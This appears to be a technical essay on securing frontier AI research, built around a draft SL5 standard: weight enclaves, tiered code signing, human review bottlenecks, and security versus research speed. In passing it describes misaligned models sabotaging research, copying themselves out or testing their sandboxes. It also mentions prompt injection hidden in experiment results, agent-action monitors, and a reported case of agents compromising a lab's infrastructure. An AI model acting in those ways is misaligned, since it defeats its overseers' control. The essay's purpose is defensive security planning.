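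Researchers can run unreviewed code in the wider network, but that code can't reach the internet. Every terminal has to be in a physically hardened area, and all data from outside goes to a staging area for screening. A researcher who typed `pip install` could get only packages that had already passed screening. A company that built the enclaves but left the rest of its research on internet-connected machines would have a much weaker system than the draft describes.

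Each enclave has to fit in one facility. A company can have several enclaves, but it can't connect them directly by network, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and list the problem as an open question.

### The rule on permitted software

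The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. In NIST's original text, the allowlisting control, CM-7(5), requires an organisation to list its authorised programs, refuse all others, and review the list at an interval it chooses. NIST notes that organisations may also break programs down into parts such as scripts and modules, but doesn't require it. A plain binary allowlist could therefore satisfy the original control.

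The SL5 version is stricter inside an enclave because all code must be tested and signed. The draft's ban on interactive coding environments rules out notebooks and, on any sensible reading, a Python prompt or a debugger that accepts code.

The draft gives little detail on the testing. It refers to another control, SA-11, but its guidance on that control mostly concerns hardware, such as counterfeit parts and physical inspection. NIST's discussion of SA-11 mentions manual code review and penetration testing as possible approaches but doesn't require either for a training script. The draft never directly requires a person to read the code, although it describes code outside the enclaves as not having passed "the full human review process", which implies that code inside has. Two companies with very different standards of review could both claim to follow the rule.

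For unreviewed code, the draft borrows the wording of a neighbouring control. Cloudaware's *CM-7(6) Least Functionality*, which reproduces NIST's text, requires user-installed software of the kinds the organisation names to run in a confined physical or virtual machine with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to research experiments but don't specify a sandbox, so the team still has to choose its layers of confinement.

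### Experiments that a model writes

A primary use case for the draft is a laboratory whose models do most of the research. A covered model inside an enclave might design an experiment, write the code and interpret the results. The code runs on a confined machine outside the enclave, so even a malicious program has no direct route to the weights.

This sends traffic both ways across the enclave's boundary, and outgoing code uses some of the limited bandwidth. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests sending out only a high-level plan and having a less capable model in the wider network carry it out.

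Incoming results need just as much care, because a results file could be a malicious pickle. A reviewed program at the boundary should accept only numbers and short text in a fixed format. Even short text can contain instructions meant to manipulate the model that reads it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably detect such instructions when a sophisticated attacker has written them.

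They also count a misaligned model as a threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. This version of the draft has no measures specifically for this threat, though many defences against a foreign state would help. A model that writes thousands of experiments has many chances to test its sandbox, so the team should treat the model's code like code from an unknown outsider.

### Who wrote the draft and what status it has

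The authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force as a project within that non-profit institute.

About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The draft says that being listed doesn't imply endorsement, so the acknowledgements don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to building anything it describes.

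Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's standard, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only measures a company must plan years ahead. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in a web copy updated on 4 June, still lists the version as 0.1. That copy doesn't appear to be on the task force's own website, which may have a later version.

The design also lacks a public test at full scale. According to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies. Until it publishes results, the enclave remains a proposal whose effect on real research is unknown.

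### What laboratories and NIST have published

OpenAI described its research infrastructure in June 2024, and the description is now mainly of historical interest. It ran research jobs on Kubernetes, allowed outbound connections only to listed destinations, and used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks. More than one person had to approve access to storage holding sensitive weights. These controls mostly restrict who can reach the weights and where data can go, rather than what a researcher's Python code does.

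Anthropic's rules on signed commits and Google's checks on Borg deal more directly with code. All three companies treat some systems more strictly than others. But none of these accounts describes a ban on interactive coding near the weights or explains which research jobs must run under the stricter rules.

NIST published a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST warns about attackers intercepting traffic between data centres that rely on public networks. NIST also lists insiders, firmware, accelerators and silent data corruption among the threats, and proposes safeguards for hardware, software, storage, networking and management.

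The two drafts overlap most on links between sites. Thiergart and colleagues require every link between facilities to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. The topics in Wiley's summary concern the data centre as a whole, so a team deciding which research code can run beside the weights will get more help from the SL5 draft.

### A three-tier example

The SL5 draft separates covered models from everything else. A company with many mid-size models may want a step in between, because those models are worth protecting but researchers change their code every day. It could use three tiers:

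| | Open tier | Signed tier | Frontier tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Public models, and the company's own up to about 1 billion parameters | Larger models below the company's capability threshold | Models expected to reach the threshold |
| Code | Anything, on confined machines | Signed bundles; automatic checks are enough | Signed bundles that a second person has read |
| Notebooks | Yes, with every cell logged | No | No |
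| Packages | From an internal mirror | Only those in the bundle | Only those in the bundle |
| New machine code during a run | Allowed | Allowed, from compilers in the bundle | Compiled and signed beforehand |
| Results | Free within the company | To the project team | Fixed formats, under a hardware-enforced limit |

The parameter count is only an illustration. A small model trained on a frontier model's outputs may be more capable than its size suggests, so the capability threshold should take priority.

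The team has to choose the tier before training starts. If it trains a model in the signed tier and then finds that the model has crossed the threshold, less carefully reviewed code has already had access to the weights, and moving the checkpoint won't recover any copy that was stolen. When the team is unsure whether a model will cross the threshold, the higher tier is the safer choice.

Code can move up after the required checks, but weights shouldn't move down. The tiers also need separate schedulers, storage accounts and administrator logins, because an intruder who takes over a shared one could use it to cross the boundary. *Configuration Management*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, includes a NIST control requiring a separately managed baseline for development and test systems. Following it here would keep a package added for notebook users out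 of the frontier image at the next update.

### One experiment from idea to frontier run

Suppose a researcher has a new rule for adjusting the learning rate in each layer of a model. If it works, training should reach the same loss in fewer steps. The experiment could move through the tiers like this:

1. **Try the idea.** The researcher tests it in a notebook on a model with 100 million parameters. An AI agent writes and runs 40 variants on confined machines, and nobody reviews the code.
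2. **Set a target.** Before using a larger model, the researcher writes down what would justify promotion, such as reaching the same loss in 5% fewer steps at three model sizes.
3. **Rewrite the winner.** The best variant becomes a 120-line module in the shared repository, with two numerical settings. The notebook, the other variants and any checkpoints stay in the open tier.
4. **Run it in the signed tier.** The build service makes a fresh bundle from the commit, and the automatic service signs it. The job trains a 7-billion-parameter model while the team records any new files, program starts and compiled code.
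5. **Review the change.** A second person reads the module and its configuration. The team then runs the job on a copy of the frontier host with worthless weights, including a crash and a restart.
6. **Start small in the frontier tier.** The review system signs the bundle with its own key. The first job runs for 500 steps from a copy of a recent checkpoint and stops automatically if the loss rises too far.
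7. **Return the results.** The researcher receives the loss curve and a few summary figures in a fixed format.

If the frontier trial fails, the researcher can't attach a debugger, so they have to work from the summary figures, reproduce the fault outside if possible, and send a fix through the same checks. The second reader only needs to read the changed lines, but the tests have to run again on the whole bundle.

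Promotion also cuts the amount of code that people must read carefully. If a team tries 200 ideas in a month, takes 20 to the signed tier and promotes 3 to the frontier tier, its second readers approve three changes instead of 200.

An intruder in the open tier will try to get malicious code promoted. They might hide it in a useful change, or alter the results to make a bad idea look good. The fresh build and repeat run in the signed tier would expose faked results and files added outside the repository. A well-disguised bug in those 120 lines could still get past the reviewer, so the frontier tier needs confinement and outbound limits even for approved code.

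### Work that needs the weights

Some research can't stay in the open tier because it needs the model's weights. The SL5 draft puts interpretability and fine-tuning inside the enclaves for this reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, also needs the weights.

The ban on interactive coding hurts interpretability research most, because researchers often decide what to examine next only after seeing the last plot. They can develop a method on a small model, then run it on the frontier model through a narrow service or a reviewed script. This works well for a known measurement, but less well when they are looking for something unexpected that the small model may not have.

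Fine-tuning is usually easier because most experiments need no new code. A reviewed program can train the model on a new dataset with new numerical settings. The dataset still has to be in a format that holds only data, and somebody should screen it for examples meant to plant bad behaviour.

Reinforcement learning is harder if the model learns by writing and running programs. The team could put the sandboxes for those programs inside the enclave, but then unreviewed code would run there. Or it could keep the model inside, run its programs outside, and send commands and results across the boundary.

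That may use a lot of bandwidth. Suppose 10,000 attempts run at once, and each produces 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token:

10,000 × 50 × 4 bytes = 2 megabytes per second, or 16 megabits per second

That is more than the 10-megabit limit used earlier to estimate how long a theft would take. If only a tenth of the tokens are commands, and the model's reasoning stays inside, traffic falls to 1.6 megabits per second. The draft suggests removing reasoning from a model's answers to save bandwidth, and the same method works here.

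The draft also suggests moving systems that exchange a lot of data into the enclave. Doing so for this kind of training would conflict with the draft's rule that model-written experiments run outside it. A company would have to accept a higher outbound limit, run fewer attempts at once, or use tasks that a reviewed program can score without running the model's code.

### Effects that appear only at scale

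A change that works on a 7-billion-parameter model may fail on a much larger one. It might run out of memory, overload the connections between accelerators or make training unstable after several weeks.

The team can find many of the engineering faults without valuable weights by building a full-size model with random weights and running it for a few training steps in the signed tier. Memory use, communication between machines and most crashes should be much the same as with trained weights. The team should delete the model afterwards, because its weights become more valuable as training continues.

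Tests on random weights won't detect an ability that develops late in training or an instability that depends on what the model has learned, so tests for these have to run in the frontier tier. To avoid a new review for every variation, the researcher can submit several versions of a method together and choose among them later by name. The bundle should also include reviewed diagnostic tools before the run starts, since nobody will want to wait for approval while thousands of accelerators are idle.

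### What leaves with the results

The separation also depends on what researchers can take out of the weight-reading systems. Loss curves are far less sensitive than the weights. Recording twenty numbers at each of 100,000 training steps produces about 8 megabytes of data, from which an intruder could learn something about the training method but very little about the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect because a competitor could use them to train an imitation, a process called distillation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, sending the next token takes about 17 bits. Sending the probability of every possible token takes about 200,000 bytes at 2 bytes each, nearly 100,000 times as much, and gives the imitation much more to learn from. A research service should therefore return only the chosen tokens unless somebody has approved an exception.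 Returning raw activations should also require approval because they can reveal weights.

A distilled model is especially hard to protect with a bandwidth limit. If researchers use a 1-terabyte frontier model to train one with 8 billion parameters, the new model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, roughly a sixtieth of the size. Under a limit that protects the large model, someone may be able to copy the small one out within hours. The draft says its limit works only if covered models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it requires other controls where they aren't.

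A distilled model should therefore stay in the frontier tier until the team has measured its capabilities. Moving it out should require a formal decision by two people, even if the model is small enough for the open tier and will eventually go to customers.

### The ideas in the open tier

An intruder who takes over the open tier could steal the methods used to produce frontier weights, even if they never see the weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this threat in their July 2026 RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems.

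The objection is serious because, according to their evidence, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A stolen method can improve several generations of models, rather than giving the thief one working model as a stolen weight file does. The thief still needs enough chips, data and skilled staff to use the method, so a criminal group may gain little from one that would be extremely valuable to a rival state.

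Separation protects weights better than it protects ideas. Researchers need the ideas to do their work, and the most valuable ones may be short enough to explain in a conversation. The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most worried about human sources, such as employees who say too much at a conference, and no control on Python code would help prevent those leaks.

The report allows a company to choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. The company could protect its weights to SL4 but its ideas only to the second of RAND's five levels for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That would be a reasonable basis for the three-tier example, provided the company makes the choice deliberately and doesn't assume the open tier holds nothing worth stealing.

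At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, fixed package versions and a separate environment for copying outside repositories. These measures would still let researchers run unreviewed code, but would limit which projects an intruder could read after taking over one account. An AI agent that writes experiments needs the same limits, because an agent with access to the whole codebase could reveal one team's work to another.

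The fourth level would change the open tier much more. It calls for sensitive workloads to run on networks with no outside connection, and bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. The SL5 draft's wider network already has no outside connection, so it protects ideas better than an ordinary research cluster.

Promotion creates a new risk of theft because it collects ideas in one place. A frontier bundle contains the final code, dependencies and settings, without the failed attempts that would waste a thief's time. The bundle store and the build service may therefore hold a better training recipe than any researcher's machine. RAND's third level includes "just-in-time coalescing of insight data into workloads", which presumably means combining the parts only when a job needs them. A team could encrypt each finished bundle so that only the frontier cluster can open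 it, and show reviewers only the module they are approving.

### Checking the separation

The team should begin by looking for copies of the weights. It should search the open and signed tiers for large tensor files, including backups, shared caches and old project folders, and compare their tensor names and shapes with those of frontier models. RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies as a way round access controls. The team should then run these tests, using worthless weights wherever a test might expose them:

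| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Use an ordinary research account to read frontier storage from the open tier | Storage refuses, and the network offers no route |
| Submit a container image built in the open tier to the frontier cluster | The cluster refuses it |
| Open a Python prompt or a notebook in the frontier tier | Neither starts |
| Return a harmless pickle as the result of an outside experiment | The boundary program refuses it |
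| Ask the research service for the probability of every token | The service refuses without a second person's approval |
| Move a small distilled model out of the frontier tier | The transfer stops until two people approve it |
| Log in to the frontier tier as an administrator of the open tier | The login fails |
| Use one research account to collect every part of a recent frontier bundle | The account can read only its own project's parts |

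Someone outside the research team should pick five recent models and ask who chose the tier for each one, when, and based on what forecast. If the decision came after training began, the team should check which code and accounts had access to that model's weights before the decision, and treat those weights as having had only the lower tier's protection.

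## Weighing the controls against research speed

Signing, review and promotion make researchers wait, and a company in a close race will be tempted to drop any control that takes too much time. A team can estimate the slowdown beforehand by counting how many experiments a researcher can try in a day.

### Counting tries

A researcher testing an idea repeats five steps: edit the code, get approval, wait for a machine, run the job and read the result. Suppose editing takes 3 minutes, waiting 1, running 4 and reading 2, and no approval is needed. The cycle takes 10 minutes, so an 8-hour day has room for 48 tries.

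If a share *p* of changes needs an approval that takes *a* minutes, then

tries per day = 480 ÷ (10 + *p* × *a*)

| Rule | Average cycle | Tries in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 minutes | 48 |
| Automatic one-minute check on every change | 11 minutes | 44 |
| 30-minute approval for the tenth of changes that touch frontier weights | 13 minutes | 37 |
| Both of these | 14 minutes | 34 |
| 30-minute approval for every change | 40 minutes | 12 |
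| 4-hour approval for a tenth of changes | 34 minutes | 14 |
| 4-hour approval for every change | 250 minutes | 2 |

Requiring a half-hour approval for every change reduces the number of attempts possible in a day by three-quarters. Requiring it only for changes that touch frontier weights cuts the number by less than a quarter. But slow approvals slow research a lot even when few changes need them, so a company that narrows its rules also has to keep its reviewers quick.

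Run length also matters. A half-hour approval barely delays a job that trains overnight, but someone debugging or adjusting a plot loses most of the day to repeated approvals. Work that involves short, repeated runs is therefore better done away from the model weights.

The formula is crude because it ignores interrupted attention. A researcher who waits half an hour will start something else and then need time to refocus on the original task, so the real figure for approving everything may be below 12. Batching raises the figure. If the researcher submits five variants for one approval, the average cycle falls from 40 minutes to 16, which allows 30 tries.

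Running experiments in parallel can completely offset the delay. With four experiments in progress, each at a different step, a researcher could still finish 48 a day under the strictest half-hour rule. But somebody would then have to approve 48 changes, which at 10 minutes of reading each would take a full 8-hour day, so one researcher would need a full-time reviewer.

An average can also hide a burden that falls mostly on one person. If an interpretability researcher in a team of ten studies the frontier model all day and needs approval every time, that researcher gets 12 tries while the other nine people get 48 each. The team's average is still about 44, but the researcher may leave for another job.

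### What happened to review at one company

Half an hour is optimistic for a careful review, particularly now that AI systems write so much of the code. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer merged per month.

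The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
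| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load mostly by approving more changes without comment. When a reviewer's load doubles and only the silent approvals increase, some changes probably get less attention than before. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, though, since a good change may need no comment.

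Careful review was also slow. In 2026, one in ten changes that received a written human comment took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge. That includes time the author spent writing as well as time waiting for approval, but it is still far longer than 30 minutes. He and colleagues found that the company kept its overall pace by sending fewer changes through careful review, not by reviewing faster.

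The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring about the missing review's effect on ordinary bugs, although the measure would miss many defects and incidents. It provides almost no evidence about security, because developers would have no reason to reverse a hidden line that copies a file and breaks nothing.

This was one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools and no frontier weights to protect, but open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot* (2026), a study of how people review code written with AI, found that 79% of the merged pull requests from people working with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that output was rising at leading open-source AI projects while reviewers wrote fewer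 comments per line, and far fewer on code from fleets of automated agents.

On a host that reads model weights, this undermines the review signature. The signing pipeline can require a second person to approve a change but can't ensure that they read it. If they don't read it, an intruder with one stolen login can get a malicious change signed just by submitting it and asking a busy colleague to approve it.

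### How much code AI systems write at the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a new bottleneck.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

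If the true gain is between two and four times, each unit of research now comes with two to four times as much code to read. A company that reviewed all its code in 2024 would need far more reviewers to keep doing so.

The number of agents has also grown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had done less work in total than the staff. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

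Anthropic also rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development that month, meaning Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding the result. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

### Agents overwhelm reviewers but don't mind waiting

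Human review of every script is no longer practical at this scale. Even if each of 30,000 agents finished only one script a day and a person could read a script properly in just 10 minutes, reading everything would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day.

People would have much less to read if they reviewed only the scripts that go near the weights. In the earlier example of promotion between tiers, 3 out of 200 ideas reached the frontier. At that rate, the agents would produce 450 scripts a day for people to read. Reading them would take 75 hours, or nine or ten full-time readers, which a large laboratory can afford.

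Agents also make some strict controls easier to live with. An agent that has to wait 30 minutes can work on something else and return with its notes intact, so it loses little from the interruption. It can put every request into a fixed format with a short list of permitted values, which people find tedious. It can also quickly rewrite a notebook as a plain script or fit an experiment into an approved configuration file.

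This is mostly reasoning, and measurements of research output with and without such rules would be better. But Anthropic's monitoring shows that agents can work with an automatic check in their path. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action on the platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds, which is faster than the one-minute check in the cycle model. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

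A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review, and only about 50 reach a human. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions the monitor allowed.

Automated code review has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai. That is very good for a check that takes no human time, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

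Agents largely solve the problem of delay but make it harder for people to read all the code. The sensible response is to run automatic checks on all of it and have people read only the small amount that can reach the weights.

### Would strict controls cost a laboratory its lead?

Some advocates of much stronger security still think the usual government methods would be ruinous. In a 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said that extreme compartmentalisation of information would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre in the desert.

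Anthropic argues that a pause in AI development could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least careful developers catch up. Its argument was not about code signing, but the same reasoning applies, because a control that slows only the laboratories that adopt it will favour those that don't.

The cycle model gives a rough estimate: a laboratory that manages 34 tries a day needs seven weeks for work that a rival at 48 finishes in five. That is a serious handicap if it lasts for years. But the estimate assumes that only the number of tries limits progress. If trying things out takes up only half of the rival's five weeks, and computation or thinking takes up the rest, the slower laboratory needs six weeks.

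The lead is also worth less if someone can steal the model. A laboratory that gains two weeks by leaving its weights exposed may let a rival state copy the finished model. Thiergart makes this point in the same talk and adds that incentives for sabotage grow as AI systems take over more of the research.

Others think strict controls can be designed to preserve productivity, and Thiergart is also among them. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to account for competitive pressure and "the need to maintain speed of innovation". Its main concession is to let unreviewed experiments run outside the Weight Enclaves. In the talk, she recommended adapting government methods where they fit, inventing new ones where they don't, and making the systems themselves much simpler.

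The two positions are closer than they seem, because the objection is strongest against rules that apply to everybody, which the draft tries to avoid. They still differ on how much useful research needs access to the weights. If each approval takes half an hour, a researcher gets 37 tries a day when 10% of changes need approval, 25 when 30% do, and 19 when 50% do. Reinforcement learning and interpretability work both increase the share of changes that need approval.

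On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, so the total allocation barely changed.

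This suggests that researchers can find other work when the strictest rules cover one class of model, but it doesn't show that the other work was as valuable. GPUs rarely stay idle in an AI company, and a researcher who switches to a second-choice experiment uses just as many. One week is also too short to show what the company lost by doing less with its best model.

Adding controls in a hurry can disrupt research, as an earlier episode shows. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its training container service and then restored it with significant new restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, though part of the drop came from a deliberate two-week pause. A company that introduces the same restrictions gradually, before an incident, should face much less disruption.

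By September, the simplest form of the competitive argument had also become harder to make. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, were both urging the industry to slow down, though they disagreed about how. If a laboratory is willing to give up some speed for safety, a half-hour delay before new code touches the weights seems one of the better ways to do it.

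On balance, the evidence favours strict rules for a small share of the work, though it doesn't support a claim that they are free.

### Making sure that somebody reads the code

A company that reserves human review for weight-reading hosts has to check that the review still happens. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, deciding in advance which changes can skip a human reader, and tracking the code that people no longer look at. No code change on a weight-reading host should skip human review.

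Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger test, which they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. They must understand the design and what the code does, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that reliably. If they fail, work on that piece stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem.

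This proposal would take up senior people's time. A team could start with one promoted bundle a month and ask the second reader which files the code opens, what it sends out and why it needs each new dependency. The team could also occasionally put a harmless but suspicious change in the review queue. Approval within two minutes would suggest that the reviewer hadn't checked the change carefully, which coverage figures wouldn't show.

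The team should also record how long each request for approval waits for an answer. When the median wait rises above the target, people start looking for ways round the rule. The remedy is to add reviewers or require review for fewer changes. Giving each reviewer more changes would only produce more silent approvals.

### Choosing controls for three machines

The choices below put the longest delays where a theft would do the most harm. The attacker categories are RAND's, and the tries per day are based on the 10-minute cycle. A team should replace the delay figures with its own measurements. A team that can't do everything at once should start with separation, because fewer changes will then need the slower controls.

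| | Staff laptop | Research cluster | Weight-reading host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to plan for | Criminal groups and corporate spies (OC3) | The same groups with a stolen research login; harmful code from an AI agent | Leading state-sponsored groups (OC4). The most capable states (OC5) also require SL5 buildings, networks and accelerators |
| Signing | Binary allowlist; signed administrative scripts | Automatic signatures for shared code; none for quick experiments | Signed bundles that a second person has read |
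| Restricted runtime | Constrained PowerShell; Python only for those who need it | Ordinary Python, with logging | Custom Python with both hooks; no notebooks or compilers |
| Confinement | Limited; send untrusted code to the cluster | A sandbox and firewall for every job | A sandbox for every job, and an outbound limit in separate hardware |
| Separation | No access to weights | No frontier weights; packages from an internal mirror | Its own network, scheduler and logins |
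| Delay | None for approved programs; up to a day for a new one | About a minute per change | About 30 minutes per change or batch |
| Tries per day | 48 | 44 | 12, or 30 in batches of five |
| Remaining gap | A researcher's Python runs any script, and an intruder can use the researcher's login | Theft of research ideas; flaws in the Linux kernel or GPU driver | A disguised change that the reader misses; insiders who work together; unsigned GPU kernels, which current accelerators still run |
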